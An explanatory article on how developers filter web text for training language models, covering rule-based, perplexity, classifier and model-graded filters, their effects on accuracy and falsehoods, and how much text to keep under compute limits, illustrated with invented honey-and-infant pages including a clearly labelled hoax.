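# Filtering training data for quality: effects on the reliability of learned systems, and the comparison with human credulity

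## Training data, filtering and reliability

Data filtering is the removal of some collected text before a machine-learning system trains on it. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, gather text from billions of web pages but train on only a small part of it because they believe cleaner text makes a better model. Considerable evidence supports this belief, though some recent evidence counts against it. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) argue in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that a developer with enough computing power does best not to filter at all.

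Which text a developer should remove from training data depends partly on how a model responds to bad text. Philosophers and psychologists have long debated the human version of this problem in terms of *credulity*, the disposition to accept a claim without first weighing the evidence for it. A person who believes whatever she hears needs more protection from liars than one who weighs what she hears. Something similar might be true of language models, though they learn very differently from people.

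### How a language model learns from text

Before training, a program splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a very long list of numbers, called *parameters*, and a fixed formula for combining them. Given a sequence of tokens, the model calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts each parameter slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

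The measure of success is the *loss*, the average penalty for wrong predictions. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, the penalty for that token is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* falls. Mohri and colleagues put the loss for random guessing at about 10.8, the natural logarithm of a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens. The best model in their comparison of filters reached 3.37, about the same loss as guessing at random among 29 tokens.

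One full pass over the training text is an *epoch*. Developers short of text run several, so that the model meets the same documents again. The arithmetic that all this takes is the *compute*, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOPs), single additions or multiplications, and estimate with a simple rule:

compute ≈ 6 × tokens processed × parameters

Of the six operations, about two go into making the prediction and four into working out the corrections. The smallest model that Mohri and colleagues trained had 15 million parameters and processed up to 100 billion tokens, which gives 6 × 100 billion × 15 million, or 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Their text held only about 670 million tokens, so the model went over it some 150 times. A token of spam takes the same compute as a token from a textbook, so a developer on a fixed budget has a reason to filter out spam even if it does no harm.

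In *pretraining*, the first and by far the largest stage of training, the model learns to predict text across a huge corpus. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers.

Most pretraining text comes from the web, and much of that from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has been copying web pages since the late 2000s and gives the copies away. Its October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages. Successive crawls overlap heavily. Of the 2.14 billion pages in the August crawl, only 0.7 billion came from addresses that Common Crawl had never visited before (Common Crawl, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). Researchers who extracted the text of every crawl before 2023 obtained 240 trillion tokens. Such an unfiltered collection is called the *pool*.

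### Filtering and its neighbours

A filter decides whether to keep or drop each document. Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, divide that decision into a function that scores the document and a rule that acts on the score. The function can be crude, such as one that gives 1 to a document of more than ten tokens and 0 to anything shorter. It can also estimate how likely the document is to be a Wikipedia article, with a rule that keeps anything scoring above 0.9.

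A document's *quality score* is a number that often comes from a classifier, a small program that learns to tell the pool of documents from a *reference set*, a small collection the developer takes as an example of good text. The developer then keeps the top-scoring share, as *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes. Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, finds no agreed definition of quality. Some researchers count variety as part of it, others measure variety separately, and most have correctness or cleanness in mind. Correctness and cleanness are different, and confusing them causes a good deal of trouble.

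The *retention fraction* is the share of the pool's tokens that survives filtering, and filtering is aggressive when this fraction is small. DCLM-Baseline, a widely used filtered dataset, contains about 3.8 trillion of the 240 trillion tokens in its pool, or between 1 and 2%.

Developers do several other things to text that are easy to confuse with filtering. The commonest is deduplication, the removal of copies. The pipeline in *CuraWeb* (2026) shows the two operations side by side. It began with 184.9 billion documents from twelve years of Common Crawl, and removing exact copies left 41.4 billion. A blocklist of web addresses known for spam and adult content then cut these to 39.1 billion. The blocklist is a filter, since it judges each page without regard to the others. Deduplication only compares pages with one another, and one copy of the worst page on the web will pass through it unharmed.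 (Usage is not quite settled. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) the variants listed under deduplication come from adjusting a rule against pages that repeat themselves internally, which on the definition above is a filter.)

Changing the mixture changes how often each text appears in training. Albalak and colleagues describe a filter as assigning each document a zero or a one, while mixing can assign any whole number, usually to a whole source at once, so books might count twice and web pages once. The two operations depend on each other. If the pool is full of hidden copies, nobody knows how often a given text will appear in training, so *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an openly documented model, recommends deduplicating first so that any repetition is deliberate.

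A developer can also rewrite the text. In *DataOrchestra*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) cut documents into chunks of at most 1,024 tokens and trained a small model to drop each chunk, which is the only filtering step, leave it alone or send it for cleaning. Cleaning can mean deleting lines of advertising, repairing grammar and broken tables, or adding explanations that the original lacked. Rewriting can save a page that a filter would discard, but the rewriting model may add invented facts, so Huang and colleagues had to check for this and remove the steps that did damage. They also found that two earlier methods gave poor average results when a model was trained only on rewritten text. *Recycling the Web* (2025) reports gains from an equal mix of rewritten and original text.

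Finally, labelling adds information about documents without removing any. Common Crawl has attached annotations made by IBM to its pages, grading their quality and sorting them by subject. Such annotations help developers choose which pages to use. A *source label* marks where a text came from or how far to trust it, and is included in the training text so that the model is trained on the label along with the document.

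In practice, developers combine these operations. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026), for instance, describes a pipeline that removes duplicates, filters by score, and labels each item by category so that developers can later select among the categories. Developers also filter fine-tuning examples. Albalak and colleagues point out that developers can use slower, more resource-intensive methods at this stage because there are far fewer candidates. Developers also tend to know better what data they need for fine-tuning, since a particular task is easier to define than general-purpose use.

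### Three parts of reliability

Whether filtering makes a model more reliable depends on which part of reliability one measures. *Reliability* here means accuracy, robustness and resistance to falsehoods together. *Accuracy* is the share of correct answers on a test that resembles ordinary use. *Robustness* is how well the model performs on inputs unlike its training data, for under-represented groups, or when a user tries to make it misbehave. *Resistance to falsehoods* is how well it avoids asserting false claims from its training text.

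A model can perform well on average and still do badly on some classes or be affected by falsehoods in its training data. *RCAP* (2026) describes methods of discarding training pictures that keep an image classifier's average performance strong but leave it doing badly on the hardest classes. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, these include cats and dogs. Wu cites a study in which deliberately corrupted text, making up 0.001% of the training data (ten tokens in every million), changed a model's outputs without changing its scores on standard tests.

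A filter can improve one aspect of reliability while worsening another. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each on differently prepared versions of the same collections. One filter removed text that a classifier scored as unlike Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. It raised results on most kinds of question answering by 1 to 6%, even though the models had less text to learn from. It also made the models more likely to produce abusive or obscene text in response to prompts designed to draw it out. A second filter, which removed toxic text, made the models produce less abuse but answer questions less well.

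It is not clear why the quality filter had its bad effect. Books may be part of the explanation, since they score high on quality and contain a lot of strong language, but Longpre and colleagues also saw toxic output rise when they removed the *best*-scoring text. Their models were small by present standards.

Later work suggests that filtering suits some purposes better than others. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that removing text related to biological threats from the pretraining data kept the unwanted knowledge out of the model, even when people later tried to put it back. Filtering toxic text has not given similar protection. The paper tentatively attributes the difference to the fact that precise technical help requires specific knowledge, while abuse does not. If so, filtering might do more to prevent specific false claims than abusive behaviour, provided that the filter can find those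 claims.

Resistance to falsehood does not by itself make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would never say anything false. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) examines how to fine-tune models to state fewer untruths, and finds that removing doubtful claims more strictly leads to less informative answers.

### Four pages about honey

Suppose that a crawl brings back four pages about honey and babies.

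- An encyclopedia entry explains, correctly and in good prose, that honey can carry the spores that cause infant botulism and that children under one should not eat it.
- A parent on a forum writes "dont give hunny to a baby, our docter said wait til there 1". This is accurate and badly spelt.
- A hoax in the form of a health article, well edited and complete with an institute that does not exist and a trial that never took place, recommends a daily spoonful of honey to protect newborns from infection.
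- A page of spam repeats "best raw honey buy cheap honey online" forty times between links.

How well a page is written does not show whether it is true. A filter that judges pages by their writing will tend to remove the parent's accurate but misspelled forum post along with the spam, and keep the well-written hoax along with the encyclopedia entry. Deduplication and rewriting do not obviously help. Deduplication leaves one copy of each page, including the hoax. Rewriting would correct the spelling in the forum post but not the false claims in the hoax.

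Spam is probably less of a worry than hoaxes. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) describes the low-scoring part of one web dataset as full of templated listings, boilerplate and scraps of advertising, whose repeated patterns mostly don't carry over to other writing. Training on it wastes compute. Even Mohri and colleagues, who would keep nearly everything, grant that false text which looks just like good text could do harm, though they did not find large amounts of it in Common Crawl. Their finding is only slightly reassuring if ten tokens in a million can be enough to do harm.

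How much filtering is needed depends on what the model learns from the hoax. The loss has no term for truth, so a model lowers it by predicting the next word of the hoax just as it does by predicting the next word of the encyclopedia. To predict the hoax well, the model may come to treat honey as good for newborns, or it may learn that pages of a certain sort recommend honey for newborns, while the encyclopedia entry and the parent both advise against it. If models mostly do the first, they absorb whatever is in their training data, and developers have to filter it. If they mostly do the second, they have something like the human habit of checking claims and sources, which psychologists call *epistemic vigilance*, and developers can leave far more of the pool alone. Training on the hoax might even help a model recognise other hoaxes. Longpre and colleagues found that removing the *least*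 toxic documents from the training data produced the models best at identifying toxic text.

Asking a model once whether babies may eat honey doesn't show whether it believes its answer, since it might only be repeating a phrase. Here, a model's *belief* is a claim that it asserts, uses in related tasks and defends when challenged. The word implies nothing about experience. Being able to complete a sentence from the hoax is not enough to meet this standard, but a model would come much closer if it included honey in a newborn's feeding plan and then argued for keeping it there.

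## How filters choose text, and what their scores measure

Developers usually run several filters in a row, fastest first, so that the slow ones have fewer pages to process. They might start with a rule about punctuation, which takes almost no computing, because running a large language model over every page on the web would take a great deal.

### Rules about language, punctuation and repetition

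A pipeline for an English-language model normally begins by discarding pages in other languages. A small classifier estimates the probability that a page is in English, and the developer sets the minimum for keeping it. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) reports a minimum of 0.65 for FineWeb, an open dataset of 15 trillion tokens built from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. All four honey pages would probably pass, although "hunny" and "docter" may bring the forum post's score closer to the minimum.

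The next filters are hand-written rules. The best-known early set belongs to C4, a dataset built from a single 2019 crawl. Its developers dropped every line that did not end in a punctuation mark or that mentioned JavaScript or a cookie policy. They also dropped whole pages that were very short, contained a word from a list of "bad words", or contained a curly bracket, which usually means computer code. Penedo and colleagues later measured how much text some of these rules removed. The curly-bracket rule removed 2.8% of tokens, a rule on word length 4.3%, and the punctuation rule about 30%. The punctuation rule also improved results the most on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending for a short passage. They decided that it removed too much text and wrote a milder rule, which discards a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation and removes about 10% of tokens.

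Two more rules come from Gopher, a language model that DeepMind described in 2021. One splits a page into lines, paragraphs and short runs of words, and discards the page if too many of these are duplicates. Gopher's developers reasoned, in a passage Mohri and colleagues quote, that "excessive repetition is often linked with uninformative content". The other requires at least two occurrences of very common English words, known as *stop words*, from this list: *the*, *be*, *to*, *of*, *and*, *that*, *have* and *with*.

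The spam page fails both rules because its one phrase contains none of the eight words and appears forty times. The encyclopedia entry and the hoax both pass because they are ordinary prose. The forum post contains only one of the eight words, "to", so a page consisting only of that post fails. The page would have passed if the parent had added "and that is what we did", even though the advice and spelling would have been the same.

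None of these thresholds came from a theory of good writing. For their own rules, Penedo and colleagues started from two versions of one 2013 crawl. One version had visibly more advertising and incoherent lists of keywords, because deduplication across all 96 snapshots had inadvertently removed most of the better pages. They computed more than fifty statistics on each version, such as average line length, and looked for values that were more common in the worse one. This gave sixteen candidate rules. They trained models on the text that each rule left and kept the three rules that raised test scores most. Together the three removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average score by about 1%. This method selects rules by their effect on test scores and doesn't require the developer to check whether they removed the right pages.

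### Perplexity

A perplexity filter uses a small language model that the developer has already trained on trusted text. The filter computes that model's loss on each page and keeps the pages where the loss is low. *Perplexity* is the same quantity on another scale:

perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 3.37, for instance, is a perplexity of 29. The developers of CC-100, a web dataset, scored pages with a model that was trained on Wikipedia and predicts each word from the few words before it. A page therefore has low perplexity if its wording would not surprise a reader of Wikipedia.

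The encyclopedia entry and the hoax should both score well because they share vocabulary and sentence structure. The forum post should score poorly because misspelt words split into unusual tokens, to which the model assigns low probability.

The spam page may score very well on perplexity. A modern model predicts each token from everything earlier on the page, so the phrase is easy to predict after one or two appearances. Suppose the loss is 8 per token on the first copy and 0.1 on each of the other 39. The average is (8 + 39 × 0.1) / 40, or about 0.3, and the perplexity is about 1.35. That is far below the perplexity of any normal prose, so the repetition rule has to run before the perplexity filter.

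### Classifiers and reference sets

The most common quality filter today is a classifier that compares the pool with a reference set. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built one to make DCLM-Baseline and compared it with the alternatives under a fixed training recipe, so that only the data differed.

They took about 200,000 examples of good text and about 200,000 random pages from web text that had already passed the rules. They trained fastText on these. It is a simple and very fast program that classifies a text by its words and short word sequences. They then scored every remaining page and kept the top 10%, so whether a page was kept depended on what else was in the pool.

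Earlier developers had mostly taken Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users linked to as their examples of good text. Li and colleagues instead combined OpenHermes 2.5, a largely machine-written collection of instructions with good responses, with highly rated posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. On an average of 22 tests, scaled so that 0 is guesswork and 100 is perfect, models with 7 billion parameters scored 41.0 with this reference set, 37.5 with a mixture like the one used for GPT-3, and 35.7 with Wikipedia alone. The pool, the program and the 10% threshold were the same each time.

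In a separate comparison, with models of 1.4 billion parameters, text that had passed only the rules gave a score of 27.5. Perplexity filtering raised this to 29.0 and the fastText classifier to 30.2. Ranking pages by how many other pages link to them lowered it to 26.1.

The encyclopedia entry and the hoax both explain something in full sentences, so both would probably score well. The stop-word rule has already removed the parent's post. It would probably have scored poorly anyway, because the Reddit posts in the reference set are highly rated explanations, which are longer and better spelt.

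### Grading by a language model

A developer can describe good text instead of supplying examples of it, and have a large language model grade pages against the description. Penedo and colleagues did this to make FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb.

They asked the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to grade 460,000 pages for educational value from 0 to 5. Grading all of FineWeb this way would have cost too much, so they used 410,000 of the grades to train a small model that predicts the grade from an *embedding*, a list of numbers that summarises a page's content and style. They used the other 50,000 to check its predictions. Even the small model needed 6,000 hours of processor time to grade all 15 trillion tokens. Keeping pages with a grade of 3 or more left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9%. A minimum of 2 leaves 5.4 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes another dataset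 built on FineWeb.

Under its instructions, Llama 3 awards each page up to five points, one at a time, and none depends on whether the page is true. A page earns the first point for some basic information on an educational topic, even if it also contains advertisements, and the second for touching on matters relevant to education. The third requires a coherent page that introduces key concepts from a school curriculum. The fourth is for a page that resembles a textbook chapter and has a clear and consistent style, and the fifth is for outstanding teaching material with detailed reasoning.

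The hoax could earn three points under these criteria. Llama 3 might well give it a lower score, since its training text must contain many warnings about honey and infants, and a dangerous falsehood is not "appropriate for educational use". That protection would be weaker for a falsehood that few pages contradict, and weaker in the small model, which learned to predict Llama 3's scores from embeddings. The parent's post might earn the first point but is unlikely to earn the third, and the spam would earn none.

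The method is still in use. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on a recent open model, lists FineWeb-Edu and FineMath among the model's training data. FineMath's developers graded mathematical pages on the clarity of their reasoning and worked solutions.

Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026), in *TBDFILTERING*, reuse the FineWeb-Edu instructions but change which pages the large model grades. They group similar pages into a tree of clusters and grade a random sample from a cluster. They keep the whole cluster if nearly all the sample is good, discard it if nearly all the sample is bad, and otherwise divide it and repeat the process on the parts. They prove that this takes few gradings if the tree contains clusters that are nearly all good or nearly all bad. Models trained on the selected text did better on eight common tests than models trained on a random selection. Busa-Fekete and colleagues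 acknowledge that the comparison with FineWeb-Edu's own filter is inconclusive, because the two used different models as graders.

Grading this way takes much less computation, but it also admits pages that no large model has graded. Suppose that 95 of 100 sampled articles on infant health are good. The filter then admits the whole cluster, which may well include the hoax.

### One pool through the filters

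The amounts of text that filters remove are hard to compare across datasets because every developer starts from a different pool. Mohri and colleagues give figures for a single pool, a random sample of about 670 million tokens from the 240 trillion that Li and colleagues extracted. They applied each of the three single filters separately to the whole sample.

| Applied to the sample | What it is | Tokens kept | Tokens left |
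|---|---|---|---|
| English classifier | single filter | 28.2% | 189 million |
| Repetition rule | single filter | 45.3% | 304 million |
| Stop-word rule | single filter | 50.4% | 338 million |
| RefinedWeb-style rules | pipeline containing these three filters and similar ones | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | pipeline that adds deduplication and the fastText classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

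RefinedWeb is a 2023 web dataset whose rules many later developers copied. If the three single filters removed text independently, together they would keep 0.282 × 0.453 × 0.504, or 6.4%. The RefinedWeb-style pipeline contains all three and others, yet it keeps 13%, so the filters must overlap a good deal, with the same pages failing several of them. The English classifier accounts for most of the text removed.

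The stop-word rule is a poor substitute for the English classifier. At least 22% of the tokens are in pages that pass the rule but fail the classifier. Some of these pages may have English menus around foreign text. Others may pass by accident, because two occurrences are enough to pass and some stop words are also words in other languages, such as "of" in Dutch and "to" in Polish.

In the full pool of 240 trillion tokens, 13% would be about 31 trillion and 2.1% about 5.0 trillion, but DCLM-Baseline has only 3.8 trillion. Deduplication probably explains most of the gap, because a small random sample contains few duplicates. Li and colleagues found that their deduplication program removed 29% of the tokens from a collection of 114 billion and 46% from one of 569 billion. The 2.1% therefore reflects both filtering and deduplication, and would be lower for a larger sample.

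FineWeb-Edu's 9% is higher than these figures, but it is a share of text that had already been through most of a pipeline. FineWeb-Edu is 3.6% of the 36 trillion tokens that Penedo and colleagues had after the language filter and the first set of rules. Whether it is wise to keep so little text depends on how much compute the developer has.

### What a classifier's score is

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* shows mathematically that a classifier's score does not measure how closely a page resembles the reference set.

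Write p_HQ(x) for the probability of drawing page x from the reference set (HQ stands for "high quality") and p_LQ(x) for the probability of drawing it from the pool. The developer trains the classifier on a mixture with equal numbers from each. Now take a page from the mixture at random, and suppose that it is x. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it came from the reference set is

s(x) = ½ p_HQ(x) / (½ p_HQ(x) + ½ p_LQ(x)) = p_HQ(x) / (p_HQ(x) + p_LQ(x))

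A perfect classifier would give exactly this number as its score. Dividing top and bottom by p_LQ(x) gives

s(x) = r(x) / (r(x) + 1), where r(x) = p_HQ(x) / p_LQ(x)

The score rises whenever r rises, so ranking pages by score is the same as ranking them by r. Unequal numbers in the mixture would change the scores but not the ranking. A page can have a high r because it is common in the reference set or because it is rare in the pool.

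Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose the reference set is an encyclopedia. Plain introductory pages about food make up 8 in every million of its pages and 4 in every million pages in the pool. Formal pages about the chemistry of nectar make up 3 in every million in the encyclopedia and 0.5 in every million in the pool.

- Plain pages about food: r = 8 / 4 = 2, and s = 8 / 12 = 0.67.
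- Formal pages about nectar: r = 3 / 0.5 = 6, and s = 3 / 3.5 = 0.86.

The plain pages are more typical of the encyclopedia, by 8 to 3, but they rank lower. If the developer can keep only pages above 0.8, the more common kind of encyclopedia page disappears from the training set. A page's score also depends on what other pages exist. If a million websites began publishing formal pages about nectar, the scores of the existing ones would fall even though their text had not changed.

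Some real classifiers pick up accidental differences between the two collections. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Thiziri Nait Saada and her colleagues found this with OpenOrca, a collection of questions and machine-written answers. Its texts are shorter than most web pages, so the classifier gave high scores to short pages. The bias went away only when they chose examples from the pool that matched OpenOrca's texts in length.

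### Does filtering find text like the reference set?

Many developers assume that training on the reference set itself would be ideal, and that they filter the pool only because the reference set is too small. If so, a model trained on filtered text should predict the reference set better as the filter becomes stricter. Nait Saada and colleagues tested this in a paper first circulated in 2025 and revised in June 2026.

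Their pool was RedPajama-V2, an open web collection of 32 trillion tokens. They turned each document into an embedding of 384 numbers and trained a classifier to separate the pool from a reference set. They then trained a model with 350 million parameters on the top-scoring share of the pool, and repeated this for different shares and several reference sets, including OpenOrca, the DCLM combination and KnowledgePile, a collection of knowledge-heavy web text. Each share was large enough to train a model without repeating text, so repetition could not affect the results.

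Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose as the filter kept less of the pool, though with a collection of mathematical pages as the reference set, it dropped again when the filter became very strict. Loss on the reference set fell at first as the filter became stricter and then rose, except when the reference set was ARC-Easy itself, where accuracy and loss improved together. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, models trained on the most strictly filtered text were worse at predicting the reference set than a model trained on the entire pool.

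If a model has learned its training text perfectly, its average loss on the reference set is

H(HQ) + KL(HQ ‖ filtered text)

H is the entropy of the reference set, the unpredictability that no model can remove. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the filtered text represents the reference set. Because H is fixed, a rising loss means that the stricter filter selected text less like the reference set. Models with 350 million parameters don't learn their training text perfectly, but it is hard to see why that alone would produce a U-shaped loss curve.

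Nait Saada and colleagues sorted KnowledgePile's documents into ten bands by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, loss on the top band fell steadily and loss on the bottom band rose sharply. Averaging the loss over all ten bands gives the U-shaped curve. The bottom bands contain the reference documents that look most like ordinary web pages, like the plain pages about food in the example above. A strict filter removes all such text from the pool, so the model never learns to predict it.

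On this account, the classifier filters the reference set as well as the pool, and the models seem to benefit. When the researchers fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the top tenth of KnowledgePile, its ARC-Easy score improved. The same amount of training on text from all of KnowledgePile did not improve the score.

They also asked whether a large enough reference set would make filtering unnecessary. They used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the pool, which gave them a new reference set big enough to train on directly. A model trained on it scored 50.1%. They then used this set to filter the pool again, and a model trained on the top 1% scored 53.8%. The second selection was much stricter than the first, so the gain could come from the strictness, the new classifier, or both. The result still shows that training on filtered text may work better than training on the reference set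 used to filter it.

### Is there a scale from dirty to clean?

If a quality score measured how clean text is, we would expect training on high-scoring text to help a model predict all text. A student of French similarly learns more from a clear recording than from a crackling one, even if she will later have to follow crackling ones. Nait Saada and colleagues formalize this idea by calling one dataset better "conditioned" than a second if a model trained on the first predicts the second better than a model trained on the second does. This can happen only when training is limited, because clean text may be easier to learn from. With unlimited training, nothing would beat training on the same kind of text as the test.

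They first tested a case where it was clear which text was cleaner. They scrambled the word order in a known share of documents and trained models at each level of scrambling. Training on less scrambled text mostly helped with more scrambled text. The pattern disappeared when they ran the same test on bands of web text sorted by quality score, with OpenOrca as the reference set. Models trained on pages from the middle of the range predicted the lowest-scoring 30% of pages better than models trained on that 30%, but they also predicted the top 5% better than models trained on the top 5%.

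The result for the lowest-scoring pages fits the idea that a filter helps by removing junk, but the result for the highest-scoring pages suggests that beyond a certain point a higher score no longer means cleaner text. Nait Saada and colleagues think that pages with middling scores may do well because they are more varied. Their definition is only one way to make "clean" precise, but it provides a reasonable test of whether the score measures how clean text is, and the scores failed that test. A filter that fails it could still be worth using.

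### Quality, style and test scores

To compare filters' scores with human judgement, Li and colleagues asked sixteen graduate students and professors in AI to judge 499 random pages as good or bad for training a language model. Three people judged each page, and on average they agreed 71% of the time. The filter closest to these judgements prompts a language model to assess whether a page is helpful. Given a page that people had approved and one they had rejected, it ranked the approved page higher about 82% of the time, against about 73% for the fastText classifiers. Yet models trained on the text it chose did worse, scoring 28.5 on the 22-test average, while those trained on text from several of the fastText classifiers passed 31. Li and colleagues suspect that people choose too narrow a range of pages. They did not instruct the judges to check facts, so the study does not show whether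 people would have made a better filter against hoaxes.

Grades for educational value depend heavily on style. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) reports that rewording a text in the style of Wikipedia raises its score from an educational classifier, enough to get a rejected text into the training set. Someone could presumably get the parent's post accepted this way without making its advice about honey any more educational.

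The filters also favour text that resembles the tests. Penedo and colleagues chose their minimum grade of 3 by comparing test scores. FineWeb-Edu raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a broad examination of school and university subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, the set of science questions that includes ARC-Easy. Its classifier favours pages on education and history over pages on business, entertainment and travel, and a model trained on its selection predicts Reddit posts less well. Someone who wanted help booking travel might define quality differently. Nait Saada and colleagues compared reference sets on several tests, and none was best on all of them.

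More worryingly, a filter might pick out the test questions themselves, which people often copy onto web pages. *Gaperon* (2025), the report on a family of French and English models, describes an experiment in which researchers hid test questions in a large body of text and scored everything with four classifiers. It argues that the DCLM classifier would raise the share of leaked questions in the training data. Li and colleagues had already checked their own results for such an effect by deleting the MMLU and HellaSwag questions that they could find in DCLM-Baseline and training a new model. The new model scored slightly higher on both tests, with 52.7 against 51.8 on MMLU and 78.4 against 77.9 on HellaSwag. Leaked questions therefore probably don't explain the gains on those two tests. A reference set full of questions and clear answers could still raise scores because most tests consist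 of questions and answers.

### Quality and truth

Quality and truth may still be connected. People who check their facts may also tend to check their spelling, and a filter that removes spam also removes some false advertising. In principle, the score itself could also reflect truth. If the reference set contained no falsehoods, p_HQ would be close to zero for the hoax, and a perfect classifier would give it a very low score.

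Real classifiers are far from this. "Infants should eat honey" and "infants should not eat honey" differ by one word, while fastText adds up evidence from hundreds of words and phrases on a page. An embedding summarizes the whole page, and it represents both the hoax and the encyclopedia entry as formal articles about honey and infant health. A filter needs some information about honey to tell them apart, and a few hundred thousand examples of good writing are a poor source of it.

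A filter can make training data less accurate by removing badly written truths and keeping well-written falsehoods. For example, a pool of 1,000 pages on honey and babies might contain 90 correct encyclopedia entries, 400 correct but badly spelt forum posts, 10 well-written hoaxes and 500 pages of spam that make no claim about babies. Of the 500 pages that make a claim, 2% are false. A filter that keeps only the well-written pages leaves the encyclopedia entries and the hoaxes, of which 10% are false. These numbers are invented, and in a real pool the forum posts might be wrong more often than the formal articles, in which case filtering would help. Both Li and colleagues and Penedo and colleagues compared their filters by test scores, which do not directly measure the share of false claims in the remaining text.

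Developers could ask for truth explicitly. *Gaperon* trained its own classifier on grades from a language model, which was told to consider accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and general usefulness. This is better than leaving accuracy out, but the hoax would do well on at least three of the other five criteria, and a single overall grade lets good grammar make up for a false claim. The grading model must also have learned the truth from its own training data, so it protects best against falsehoods that are already widely contradicted.

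The two mistakes probably do different amounts of harm. Losing the parent's post does little harm as long as the encyclopedia entry stays, because the same warning is still in the training data. Losing information that only people like the parent write down, such as how a remedy turned out at home, would do more. Keeping the hoax adds a false claim to the training data, in the same style as the pages the filter selects as good.

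## How much text to discard when computing power is limited

A quality score ranks the pages in a pool, and how far down the ranking a developer should go depends largely on compute. A developer with enough compute to train on only a small part of the pool loses nothing by discarding some of the rest, since the model would never have reached it. She can train on a random part or a selected part, and the selected part usually produces a better model. Busa-Fekete and colleagues found that their selection beat a random one. Both models had trained on 172 billion tokens, so filtering did not reduce the amount of training text.

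Discarding text starts to have a drawback when the filter leaves less text than the developer has the computing power to train on. The developer must then train for less time, repeat the same text, or loosen the filter.

### Too strict, even with text to spare

*An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) gave early evidence against keeping only the very best text, even when a developer has a large pool to choose from. The developers of GPT-3 had recently discarded about 98.7% of their web text without publishing a detailed test of that choice.

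Gao filtered Common Crawl at six strengths, discarding between 41% and 93% of documents, and trained a model of 1.3 billion parameters on each result. Every model received 40 gigabytes of text, since Gao ran the stricter filters on more raw pages. A shortage of text therefore can't explain the differences between the models. Average accuracy on 13 tests rose and then fell as the filter became stricter. On almost every test, the best model came from a filter weaker than the strictest one.

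He attributed the fall to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to lose its value once people use it as a target. His classifier compared pages with those that Reddit users had linked to. A lenient threshold mostly removes junk, which looks nothing like those pages. A strict threshold also removes decent pages and keeps those most like the pages linked on Reddit.

To check this, Gao trained a second classifier to recognise text that reads like a book. Junk does not read like a book, so a filter that selected good writing in general should have raised the share of book-like text. The share stayed roughly level until the filter discarded about 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. Text resembling medical abstracts began to disappear earlier.

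Gao tested only one classifier, on models that are small by present standards, and several of his 13 tests showed no clear trend. He did not expect his thresholds to apply to other filters. Li and colleagues later got good results with a strict threshold and a different reference set. The best threshold evidently depends on which text the classifier scores highly, and a developer can filter too strictly even when enough text remains.

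### How much text a model needs

Developers estimate how much text a model needs from the *Chinchilla scaling law*, a formula from 2022 that predicts loss:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The first term falls as the model grows, and the second falls as the amount of training text increases. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, α, β and E from many training runs.

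Because compute is about 6 × N × D, a developer on a fixed budget must train a larger model on less text. The fitted α and β are close to each other, so the best use of a larger budget is to increase model size and the amount of text in proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. The law is named after Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) notes that Chinchilla outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on a similar budget because it was trained on four times as much text.

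At 20 training tokens per parameter, a model with one trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens and about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. Training it on DCLM-Baseline, which has 3.8 trillion tokens, would take about 5.3 passes through the dataset.

### What repetition costs

Muennighoff and colleagues measured how repeating text affects loss by training more than 400 models, with up to 8.7 billion parameters, on parts of the C4 dataset. In one comparison that held compute fixed and varied only the amount of distinct text, a model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model trained for one pass over 178 billion tokens. Further passes helped less and less, and very little after about 16. In some runs with 44 passes, the loss began to rise partway through training.

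They summarised these results in a formula for what repeated text is worth:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, and R is the number of passes after the first. D′ is the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as all the passes combined. R* determines how quickly repetition loses its value, and their fitted value is about 15. In the example, U is 3.8 trillion and R is 4.26, so D′ is about 17.9 trillion. The table applies the formula to longer training on the same 3.8 trillion tokens.

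| Tokens processed | Passes | Worth in fresh tokens | Share of full value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.2 trillion | 4 | 14.1 trillion | 93% |
| 20 trillion | 5.3 | 17.9 trillion | 90% |
| 40 trillion | 10.5 | 30.6 trillion | 76% |
| 60.8 trillion | 16 | 39.8 trillion | 66% |
| 100 trillion | 26.3 | 50.3 trillion | 50% |

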